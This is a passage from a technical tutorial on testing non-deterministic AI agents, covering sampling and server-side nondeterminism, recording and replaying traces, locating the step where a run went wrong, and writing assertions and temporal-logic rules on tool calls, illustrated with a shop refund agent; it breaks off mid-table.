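# Testing non-deterministic agents: tracing decisions, injecting tool failures and checking recovery

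## Why the same agent takes different paths

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it decides the task is finished. Agents are harder to test than ordinary programs because an agent given the same task and instructions twice can take different actions and reach different results.

For example, a refund agent for an online shop might receive a message from a customer who says that order A173 arrived damaged and asks for the money back. The agent's tools are functions it can call by name to find the customer, look up an order, read the refund policy, check eligibility and issue a refund. The model only writes text. A program around it, called the scaffold, gives it the customer's message and the list of tools. When the model writes a tool call, such as a request to look up order A173, the scaffold runs the tool and adds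 the result to the context, which is the text the model reads before its next choice. This repeats until the model writes a reply to the customer instead of another call. A run is one such attempt from start to finish, and a trace is the ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls, arguments and results.

Given the same message, the agent may take different steps from one run to the next. In one run it finds the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund and replies. In another it may first ask for a photograph, or pass the case to a human. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial that uses a similar support agent, sorts the causes by the layer at which they enter. The main ones for a tester are the random choice of tokens, differences in the arithmetic on the model's servers, and changes in the external systems that the tools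 use.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probability out when it is high and concentrates it on the top score when it is low. A random draw from these probabilities picks the token. Hydari and Iqbal work an example with four candidates for the agent's next action, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (They treat each action as one token. Real models split such names into pieces, and two runs part at the first piece that differs.)

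| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate to a human | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, this agent would look up the order in about 64% of runs and escalate in about 20%, even though the customer's message and the model are the same in every run.

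The draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, so anyone who controls the generator's seed, the model, the context and the numerical conditions can repeat it. Some commercial services accept a seed and try to reproduce results, but don't guarantee it. Another option is to set the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one. Some providers no longer allow this. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rejects every temperature except the default of 1.

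### Rounding at temperature 0

Even where a tester can set the temperature to 0, identical requests do not always get identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects most of the usual explanation, which is that a graphics processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order and adding up their results in that order changes the rounding. Generating text with a language model typically involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got the same bits every time.

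Its own explanation starts from the same fact about rounding: computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step. If it subtracts the two large numbers first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums of this kind, and they change only if something changes the order of addition.

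The same request can get slightly different scores for the possible next tokens depending on how busy the server is. The server groups waiting requests into a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up the numbers for one request by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits one request's sum across several cores and adds the partial sums at the end. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. The difference usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost tied for first place, it can swap them, and the model then generates everything after that point from a different context.

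To see how often this happens, the lab prompted Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 for a response about the physicist Richard Feynman. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct texts, and all were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Within a single response, these differences mostly affect the wording rather than the final answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0, varying only the server load. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16, respectively. An agent calls the model at every step, so such differences have more chances to affect what it does. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason,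 Silva and Monperrus, 2026), a study of 60,000 coding-agent runs, found that scores still varied at temperature 0.

The fix is batch-invariant computation, in which the software adds up each request's numbers in one fixed order, whatever else is in the batch. With it, all 1,000 of the Feynman texts came out identical. It is slower, because the fixed order is often not the fastest one. In the lab's own test, on the smaller Qwen3-8B, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with an improved attention routine. In live service, it can also slow down requests that don't need determinism. *LLM-42* (Gond and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch through the slower routines and cut throughput by 56%. Xin and colleagues have since reduced the slowdown. In their measurements, their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per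 token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of two common serving engines.

Fixing the arithmetic routines is not enough. *Vosti* (Qin et al., 2026) points out that a server's scheduler and cache must also behave deterministically, because they help decide what those routines receive. These fixes help only testers who run the model on their own hardware or whose provider offers a deterministic mode. A team that rents its model from a large company can't control which other requests share its batch.

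### A changing environment

Even if the shop's model answers identically every time, the refund agent can still take a different path tomorrow. The thirty-day return window may have closed overnight, or someone may have edited the policy page. The first test run may itself have refunded order A173, so the eligibility check in the second run correctly returns a refusal. The payment service may be slow, so the scaffold's time limit cuts off a call that succeeded the day before.

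Memory and processor limits also matter, mostly for agents that run code. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The agent succeeded 6 percentage points more often with no limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes, and success rates stayed within the noise. Beyond that, the agent could use solutions that tight limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science libraries, which works with generous memory but otherwise uses it all up before the agent has written any of its solution. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure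 the effect.

Test environments also change over time. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports an audit of the same task set that found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. It lists changes to outside software after a benchmark's release as one general cause of defects. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts.

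Testers can do more about the environment than about the other two sources of variation. When tools return stored answers, the environment stays the same between runs, and any remaining variation comes from the model and its servers.

### How small differences grow

One different word usually changes little in a conversation, but in an agent it can lead to a different tool call. That call returns a different result, which the scaffold adds to the context for every later choice. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that start from identical states, call different tools, and diverge further over time.

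Suppose that two runs which have agreed so far have a 0.95 probability of agreeing on the next step. The probability that they agree on all six steps of the refund task is then 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. Over 20 steps it falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so nearly two-thirds of pairs diverge at some point. If the probability of agreement at each step is 0.99 instead, the 20-step figure is about 0.82.

The 0.95 rate is an assumption, and a real agent's rate varies from step to step. An agent has little to decide when it looks up an order whose number is in the customer's message, but much more when it is told to "check whether this customer deserves an exception". Two runs can also take different paths and both succeed, for example when one reads the policy before looking up the order and the other reads it afterwards.

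Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied where runs diverge in a deployed agent that answers questions from product documentation. They ran each of 739 questions ten times and compared the answers in pairs. In about a quarter of the pairs, the answers differed in substance. For these pairs, they used the traces to find the first step at which the runs acted differently. That step was a search in 43.9% of the differing pairs, and in 20.1% the runs first differed only in the number of searches the agent sent at once in its first round. Only 18.0% of the differing pairs matched until the agent wrote the answer.

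### Two measurements of consistency

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models in a deliberately fixed environment, where ten simulated tools for contacts, calendars, email and the like always returned the same output for the same input. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all well behind the best of December 2026. Each model attempted each of 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs.

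Yagubyan scored them in two ways. Tool-sequence similarity compares the order of the tools. The score for a pair of runs is 1 − d/n, where d is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, and n is the length of the longer list. If one refund run makes five tool calls and another skips only the policy call, the score is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Argument consistency compares what the agent passed to the tools. It is the number of name-and-value pairs that two calls share, divided by the number of distinct pairs that appear in either. Two refund calls with the same order and amount, one giving the reason as "damaged" and the other as "arrived damaged", share two pairs out of four and score 0.5.

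Average tool-sequence similarity was 0.87, and average argument consistency was 0.69. The gap is real but probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because argument consistency compares calls by position. If a run skips a step, its later calls are compared with calls to other tools, which lowers the argument score even though the true difference is in the order. Argument consistency fell to 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 for well-specified tasks.

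When runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. This is only limited evidence that agents tend to diverge early, because easy tasks took about two tool calls on average and hard ones about three, which left few later steps in which runs could differ.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) used somewhat longer runs and tested three models newer than Yagubyan's (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) and the older Llama 3.1 70B. Each question needed facts from several places, and the agent had three tools: one to search a fixed set of documents, one to open a document, and one to give its final answer. Across 200 questions, with ten runs each at temperature 0.7, the models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per question.

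Mehta also measured how often pairs of runs agreed at each step on 100 of these tasks. Llama's agreement was 0.38 at step 1, 0.27 at step 2 and 0.13 at step 3. Claude's was 0.74 at step 2. Both models are well below the 0.95 used in the calculation above. The exact levels are uncertain, because Mehta elsewhere counts only 4–6% of tasks as diverging by step 2 for Claude and GPT-5. That is hard to reconcile with an agreement of 0.74 unless the two measures define "the same action" differently. But the difference between the models is too large for this discrepancy to explain.

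A smaller test repeated the comparison at temperature 0, with 20 questions and five runs of each. Claude and Gemini followed the same sequence in all five runs of every question. Llama still averaged 2.3 distinct sequences per question, and GPT-5 averaged 1.4. The documents never changed, so the serving effects described above are the most likely cause of Llama's variation. GPT-5's average was only slightly higher at temperature 0.7 (1.6), so its endpoint may have ignored the setting.

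### Which differences matter

Most differences in wording are harmless. In Yagubyan's runs, fewer than 5% of final replies matched exactly, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order. Gupta and colleagues found that repeated answers scored 0.90 for shared meaning but only 0.49 for shared wording. However, in 185 of their pairs, the agent took the same steps and then stated contradictory facts.

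Agents tend to fail more often when their choice of tools varies between runs. In Yagubyan's study, combinations of model and task with a tool-choice similarity above 0.90 had 90.2% of runs correct, against 61.2% for those below. Argument consistency was not significantly related to success. This is weak evidence that varied tool choice causes failure, because the marking scheme required certain tools, so a run that left one out failed partly by definition. Hard tasks may well also produce both varied runs and wrong answers. In Mehta's study, questions on which a model used at most two sequences had 82–87% correct answers, against 41–65% where it used four or more. When Mehta held difficulty constant, the link became much weaker for GPT-5 and Llama and disappeared for Claude.

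The finding about arguments also does not carry over to every tool. Searching for "Alice" or "alice" finds the same contact, but issuing a refund of $400 instead of $40 changes how much money the customer receives.

Yagubyan suggests comparing only the first two tool calls of each run with a reference trace and flagging any run that departs from it. However, Mehta tested whether agreement at step 2 predicts a correct answer and found it close to chance for every model (0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance). Mehta's test is more direct, and it suggests that such a monitor would flag many departures without identifying which are errors. Consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee correct answers either, since 61% of Claude's wrong answers came on questions where it took nearly the same path every time.

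### What happens to an ordinary test

An ordinary software test runs the program once and compares its output with the output the programmer expects. If the expected output for the refund agent is the sentence "We have refunded $40 for order A173," the test will fail on nearly every run, including runs in which the agent did everything right. Comparing the list of tool calls instead is an improvement, but that test still fails whenever the agent reads the policy before it looks up the order.

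A single pass is also weak evidence. If a fault makes the agent refund the wrong amount in one run out of five, a single run will miss the error four times out of five. A team in the habit of rerunning failed tests until they pass will soon do the same with the test that caught the error.

Fixing the seed and freezing the tools, where both are possible, makes the test repeatable, but it then checks only one of the many paths that customers will encounter. A small edit to the instructions can send the agent down another path and break the test even though nothing is wrong. A test can safely require much less than the full text or trace of a good run. For order A173, it can require one refund of the amount the customer paid, made after a check that the order was eligible.

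## Recording a run so that its decisions can be traced and replayed

To check that an agent issued a single refund for the amount the customer paid, testers need a record of what it did. The agent could reply "We have refunded $40" after refunding $50 or nothing. A list of tool names would show that it issued a refund, but not the amount. Testers have to decide what to record before the run starts, because they often can't repeat the run later to collect missing data.

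### What a trace must hold

The points worth recording are those where a second run could differ from the first: each call to the model, each call to a tool, and each decision about which part of the program runs next. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool that saves the input and output at every such point. It also numbers repeated calls, so that the third model call in a loop has its own entry. For the refund agent, a full record would include:

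- The versions of the model and the scaffold, and the sampling settings. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends storing both the settings that the tester requested and those that actually went to the provider.
- The whole context at each step. Without it, nobody can restart the agent from that step.
- Each tool call with its arguments, and the raw result before the scaffold shortens or reformats it. Otherwise a tester can't tell a wrong answer from the tool apart from a fault in the scaffold.
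- The time of each step and its parent, which is the earlier step whose result the model had just received. Agents can send several calls at once, and the parent shows which calls came from the same choice.
- The state of the outside system before and after the run, taken from that system and not from the agent's account of it.

Below is a shortened trace of a run that went wrong. The item's list price was $50, but the customer paid $40 after a $10 discount.

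| Step | Parent | Time | Action | Raw result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10:02:11 | find_customer(email = "lee@example.com") | customer C88 |
| 2 | 1 | 10:02:14 | look_up_order(order = "A173") | list price 50.00, discount 10.00, paid 40.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 10:02:14 | read_policy(topic = "damaged goods") | "Refund the amount paid." |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 10:02:18 | check_eligibility(order = "A173", amount = 50.00) | eligible |
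| 5 | 4 | 10:02:21 | issue_refund(order = "A173", amount = 50.00) | refund R501 completed |
| 6 | 5 | 10:02:24 | reply to the customer | "We have refunded $50 for order A173." |

The payment service had no refund for A173 before the run and a $50 refund afterward. No tool returned an error. The eligibility tool approved the request because it checks the date and the reason but not the amount.

### Formats, storage and privacy

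OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It stores each operation as a span, a record with a name, start and end times, attributes and a link to a parent span. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names so that one company's software can read another's traces. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, lists nine types of operation in its documentation, including "invoke_agent" for a run of the agent, "chat" for a call to the model and "execute_tool" for a tool call. A shared conversation ID groups spans from the same conversation.

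OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, an earlier design stored every message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to query. Version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls, and version 1.41 required each tool span to carry the tool's name. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that, as of August 21, they still had the status "Development" and no official release. A team that uses them should therefore store the version number with each trace.

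A trace can follow the conventions and still lack the data needed for replay. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* made capturing prompts and responses optional, and required software that captures them to offer a way to turn this off, partly for privacy. With capture off, the trace shows that the model made a choice but not the input it received. The tester also has to record the state of the payment service separately.

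Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), logs the status of an evaluation, its settings, and every task attempted. For each call to the model, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the messages sent to the model, the tools it could use, the settings, the output, any retries and errors, and the raw request to the provider.

Storing the full context at every step takes a lot of space. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final context has 100,000 tokens, but the 100 stored contexts have about 5 million in total. Inspect now stores a repeated message only once. UK AISI's *Log Files* reports that Inspect's storage changes shrink logs about tenfold on typical agent benchmarks, and by more on longer tasks.

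Traces also copy whatever the customer wrote, along with names, addresses and order details. Chronicle removes secrets before writing to disk and keeps the structure that the tests need. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a recorder that strips access keys from the headers of saved requests, and calls the resulting files safe to keep alongside the test code. Stripping the headers isn't enough for a refund agent, because the customer's message is in the body of the request. If a team replaces an email address with an invented one, it should use the same replacement throughout the trace, or later calls will no longer match the recorded ones.

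### Three ways to re-run a recording

In a full replay, the scaffold runs again, but every answer from the model and the tools comes from the recording. Docker's recorder does this for model responses, returning the stored one whenever the scaffold sends a matching request, so a test takes milliseconds and costs nothing. Because the model never runs, a passing test shows only that the scaffold still handles these particular answers correctly, which means it parses the tool calls, passes on the right arguments and stops when it should.

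Docker proposes recording an expensive model's answers once and then trying 100 versions of the agent's configuration against the recording. This can reveal a version that breaks the scaffold, but not which instructions work best, because the model wrote the stored answers under the original instructions. Docker advises making a new recording after a significant change to the instructions.

A tester can instead run the model live and replay only the tool results. This works until the agent makes a call that the original run did not make, such as reading the policy on photographs. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore recommends an explicit rule for unmatched calls. The tester can stop the run, pass the call to a simulated tool, or, as in *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), let later calls go to the real tools. If the rule for matching calls is too strict, a refund with the reason "arrived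 damaged" won't match one with the reason "damaged". If it ignores the arguments, a request to refund $400 will receive the recorded confirmation for $40.

A passing replay shows that the current model can complete this case once, given the recorded tool results. Testers should separately count the runs that diverge from the recording. If they discard those runs, the pass rate will cover only runs in which the agent behaved much as it did in the recording.

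The third option is to replay the run up to a chosen step and continue live from there. DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* describes one way to do this, in which software saves a checkpoint after every model and tool call and a developer can start a copy of the run from any checkpoint. A pass shows that the agent, or a repaired part of it, does the right thing from that exact situation, but not that the agent will avoid the situation next time. After a change of model, the replay may test a situation that the new agent would never reach.

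This kind of replay can test a repair to a tool, which full replay can't. In one of Chawla and Koul's six test incidents, an agent issues a refund whose size comes from the order number, and the repair caps the amount inside the refund tool. Full replay returns the tool's recorded output, so the new code never runs and the test fails both before and after the repair. Chawla and Koul instead replayed the model's first output and ran the tool live. In all six incidents, their tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

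They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as turning "more than" into "at least". The tests with live tools caught 51 of them, and full replay caught none. Of the other 141, 110 did not change the tool's decision on the recorded input, and 31 changed only details that the tests were designed to ignore. A recording therefore tests only one input, and checking the cap near its limit requires another case. The study used simulated models, so it shows that the method works as designed but not how often a real agent would pass.

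Restarting from a step also requires the outside system to be in the state it was in before that step. To restart the refund run at step 5, the payment service must have no refund for A173. If refund R501 is still there, the service may reject the second refund, or the customer may receive the money twice. Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox, a safe copy of the outside system, for tools that can do damage.

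### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A tester can compare a good run and a bad run of the same task. The edit distance that Yagubyan used to score similarity also shows which calls in the two runs correspond. Suppose the good run read the policy before looking up the order, then checked eligibility for $40 and refunded $40. The first difference is that the bad run requested the order and the policy together, which is harmless because both runs had both results before using either. The next difference, the amount in the eligibility check, is the first that matters. By that check, the agent had already chosen the $50 that it wrongly refunded at step 5.

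Re-running from the suspected step can confirm this. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restarts a run many times at each step, lets the model choose again and continue to the end, and compares how often the outcome is bad. Suppose the refund agent refunds the wrong amount in 4 of 20 runs restarted at step 4, but in all 20 restarted at step 5, because by then its context includes an approved check for $50. Restarting at step 1 might also give 4 in 20, even though nothing went wrong there, because those runs also make a new choice at step 4. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, which is step 4 in this example.

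Some failures need two mistakes, for example a wrong amount and then a skipped confirmation that would have caught it. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so testing one step at a time attributes the whole failure to each. For these cases Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the effect of each step over many combinations of the other steps. In a simulated process with two equally responsible steps, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah checked both methods only on simulated processes with known causes. Both also require many partial runs, since 20 continuations from each of six steps make 120.

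### How well automatic methods find the faulty step

Often there is no good run to compare with the failed one, or too many failures to read by hand. A language model can then read the trace and name the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of labelled failures on which the paper's best method found the exact step 14.2% of the time. Later methods do considerably better, but on failures that arose naturally they still miss the faulty step about half the time or more.

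A failed run usually contains many mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) counted 381 mistakes in 50 failed runs, but only one in each run was critical. The agent later repaired 62% of the others. Their method follows each mistake through the trace to check whether the agent repaired it and whether it had a lasting effect.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. Its software writes checks based on the tools, the policy and the trace so far. For example, it counts the T-shirt options in a tool's result and compares the count with what the agent told the customer. A language model then reads the list of violations and picks the step where the failure occurred. On retail tasks with GPT-5, this raised accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%. A one-pass version did as well on those tasks and cost about $0.18 per trace,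 compared with $0.05 for the model alone. The violations can mislead the model. In one run, the agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF, but the diagnosis pointed to a safety block much later in the trace.

The table also includes results from three other 2026 studies. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues) maps how later steps use earlier ones, *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) collects unusually long failures, and *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues) trains a small classifier on labelled failures.

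| Failed runs | Origin of the error | Average steps | Study | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 customer-service runs | natural | 29 | Qi and colleagues | 52.8% |
| 86 coding runs | natural | 120 | Qi and colleagues | 24.4% |
| 1,140 long runs of five kinds | natural | 156 | Zhang and colleagues | 24.1% |
| 184 runs from Who&When | natural | 22 | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| 218 runs of three agent systems | natural | 27 | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
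| 300 runs from Who&When Pro | injected | about 8 in the full set | Deng and colleagues | 80.3% |
| 6,257 runs from Who&When Pro | injected | 6 | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |

The models used for these figures include GLM-5.2 in Deng and colleagues' work and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Zhang and colleagues', both weaker than the best models of December 2026. The choice of model can matter as much as the method. On the customer-service runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 52.5% of the faulty steps when Qi and colleagues just gave it the trace and asked it to find them, nearly the same share as their full method found.

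The high scores on injected errors are weak evidence of performance on real failures. To build *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then injected an error, so that they knew which step was faulty. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that injecting errors this way leaves clues in the text. In the two agent systems that recorded reasoning, a simple classifier found 95–100% of the errors from each step's reasoning in isolation. In one of the systems, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error. Models trained on those traces scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

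Training on injected errors can still help with natural ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) built more than 2,000 labelled examples by breaking successful runs and correcting failed ones. The small model trained on them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18% on Who&When, whose failures are natural.

People also disagree about the faulty step when runs are long. In LongRCA Bench, two annotators of the same trace chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Some of the low accuracy on long runs is therefore probably due to uncertainty about which step is correct. Finding the approximate location is easier. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labelled error in 71.7% of the Who&When runs, which is close enough for a tester to know where to start reading and which steps to re-run first.

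### What written reasoning can explain

Many agents write out their reasoning before they call a tool. The trace records this text but not the computation that produced it, so the text may omit the cause of a mistake. The refund agent might write, "The policy covers damaged goods, so I will refund $50." This gives a reason for the refund but not for the amount, which the model may have taken from the first price in the order record. The written reasoning can still influence what follows, because it becomes part of the context.

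Xu and Gao's examples include an error whose cause is known. An agent in a text game declares that a book is ready to be placed, although it has not found the book. The researchers who built the benchmark had caused this error by adding an instruction to the model's prompt at that step. Someone who read the step without seeing the instruction would probably conclude that the agent had lost track of the game.

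Models that diagnose failures rely heavily on this text. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from 311 traces of this agent, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. The drop doesn't show whether the reasoning is true.

A better way to test a suspected cause is to change it and re-run the agent from that step. Shah's software allows this for both tool results and earlier messages. For the refund agent, a tester could edit the recorded order so that the amount paid comes before the list price, then restart from step 4 many times. If the agent now asks for $40 much more often, the sequence of the prices was part of the cause, even if the agent gave a different reason for its choice.

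## Writing checks on intermediate actions

Suppose the refund agent handles order A173 twice. In the first run it checks that the order is eligible, refunds $40 and replies, "We have refunded $40 for order A173." In the second run it does the same but skips the eligibility check. The replies and the payment service's records match because the order was eligible, so only the trace shows that the second run skipped the check. If the agent skips it for a customer whose return window has closed, the shop will pay a refund it doesn't owe.

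An assertion is a condition that code can check against a trace or an end state. The table lists six kinds, roughly from strict to loose, and gives an example of a run that each kind judges incorrectly.

| Kind of assertion | For order A173 | A run it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence | The agent calls find_customer, look_up_order, read_policy, check_eligibility and issue_refund, in that order, and nothing else | Rejects a correct run that reads the policy first |
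| Required order, extra steps allowed | check_eligibility comes before issue_refund | Misses a run in which the check returns "not eligible" and the agent refunds anyway |
| Required and forbidden calls | The agent calls issue_refund exactly once and never calls delete_customer | Rejects a correct run in which the tool refuses the first call for lack of a reason and the agent sends it again |
| Limits on arguments | The refund is for A173 and at most $40 | Misses a refund of $4 |
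| Grounding | Every amount and order number in the reply appeared in a tool result | Misses the $50 refund in the earlier trace, because the order record gave $50 as the list price |
| End state | The payment service shows one refund of $40 for A173 | Misses the run that skipped the eligibility check |

Checking for an exact sequence of tool calls suits a full replay, where only the scaffold can change the calls, but it is usually too strict for live runs. A 2026 guide to behavioural testing from the software company Red Hat uses a looser check that pairs each test message with the set of tools the agent should call. The set for "Hello" is empty, which catches an agent that searches the web whenever someone greets it. Comparing sets ignores order and repetition, so it can't distinguish two refunds from one. Red Hat advises reviewing the sets whenever the team adds tools, changes the prompt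 or switches models, and waiting to write them if the tools still change every week.

Combining several kinds of check in one rule removes most of the errors in the table. For the refund agent, a tester could require every refund in the trace to come after an eligibility check that returned "eligible" for the same order, and to equal the amount paid in the order record. This rule catches the skipped check, the ignored refusal and the wrong amount, while letting the agent read the policy at any point.

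### Checking that answers came from the tools

A grounding check searches the tool results for each name and number in a reply. It catches an agent that invents a refund number, but it can also reject a correct reply. If the agent refunds $40 and $25 and writes "a total of $65", the check rejects the reply because no tool returned 65.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked three models which file defines a given function or class in 16 Python projects. The agents could list directories and read files, but the grounding check counted only what they had seen in files they opened. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in about half of its runs, but none of those correct answers passed the check. This is probably partly because the model remembered well-known projects from training. Across the three models, correct answers fell from 52% on the most popular projects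 to 24% on the least popular, though the projects also differed in size and complexity. The check was also strict, failing an agent that found the right path in a directory listing but didn't open the file.

Under a stricter prompt, the models had to state only what they had read or say that they didn't know. More runs passed, but mostly because the models refused to answer. A refusal contains no names to look up, so it passes automatically. A tester therefore needs a second assertion to check that the agent answered the question.

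Claims that something does not exist need a different check, because there is no value to find. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) lists the places an agent must search before making such a claim. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro replied that a colleague had not created a page, although the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Two language models that saw only the question and the reply scored it 0.90 and 0.85. The refund agent should have to query the payment service before it replies, "We have no record of a refund for A173."

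### Rules about order and time

Linear temporal logic is a notation for rules about sequences of events. Its two basic operators are G, "always", which means that a condition holds now and at every later step, and F, "eventually", which means that it holds now or at some later step. AgentLTL is a rule language for agent traces built on this logic, and Elkoussy and Perez give this example:

G(search → F cite)

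The rule requires a citation at some point after every search. The trace "search, search, cite" satisfies it because the citation comes after both searches. The trace "search, cite, search" breaks it because no citation follows the last search.

Whether a trace passes can depend on exactly how a rule's terms are defined. AgentLTL's appendix treats "the agent called cite" as true if the call occurs anywhere in the trace, so the second trace would pass under that definition. Testers can catch such problems by running each new rule on a trace that should break it.

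Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write "refund only after a policy check" as:

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

Here ¬ means "not", U means "until" and ∨ means "or". The rule requires that the agent either makes no refund until it has made the check or never makes a refund. Without the second condition, the rule would reject a run in which the agent correctly passes the case to a human before checking anything.

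Software can test this rule before a refund goes out by adding the proposed call to the trace so far and checking whether the call would permanently break the rule. If the agent proposes a refund with no earlier check, nothing it does later can fix that, so the software can block the call. The rule G(refund → F confirm) requires a confirmation after every refund. The agent may still send the confirmation later in the run, so the rule stays pending and is broken only if the run ends without one. Adding a deadline, such as "within two steps", lets the software decide sooner.

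### The compliance score

AgentLTL combines many rules into one score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Elkoussy and Perez sort their rules into six kinds and give each kind a weight. The table applies those weights to three runs of the refund agent, with one rule of each kind.

| Rule | Weight | Correct run, reads the policy first | Refunds $50 | Skips the eligibility check |
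|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds instead of escalating | 2.0 | kept | kept | kept |
| Looks up order A173 | 1.5 | kept | kept | kept |
| Makes all five calls in the reference order | 4.0 | broken | kept | broken |
| Checks eligibility before refunding | 3.0 | kept | kept | broken |
| Refunds exactly once | 3.0 | kept | kept | kept |
| Refunds exactly $40 for A173 | 1.0 | kept | broken | kept |
| **Score** | 14.5 in total | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

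The first run is correct, but it scores lower than the run that overpaid the customer. Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments a low weight so that one early arithmetic error would not drag down the whole score. That makes sense for their benchmark, but a shop should drop the full-sequence rule and fail any run with the wrong amount, whatever its score. The score is more useful for comparing versions of an agent than for deciding whether a single run passed.

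### What happened when software blocked calls

The AgentLTL benchmark has 12 task patterns, such as loops, branches and lists in which every item needs processing. The tools do simple integer arithmetic under names like "tool_a", so a model can't guess the procedure from the names and has to follow the one in its prompt. For each task, code carries out the procedure to produce a reference trace of 2 to 50 calls, the correct answer and the rules. Seven open-weight models, all weaker than the best models of December 2026, made 360 runs each in each of three settings:

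- With no blocking, the software scored the trace after the run.
- With "block-and-warn", it stopped any call that broke a rule and sent the model a warning, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged.
- With "soft-block", it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance: no blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: no blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
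|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
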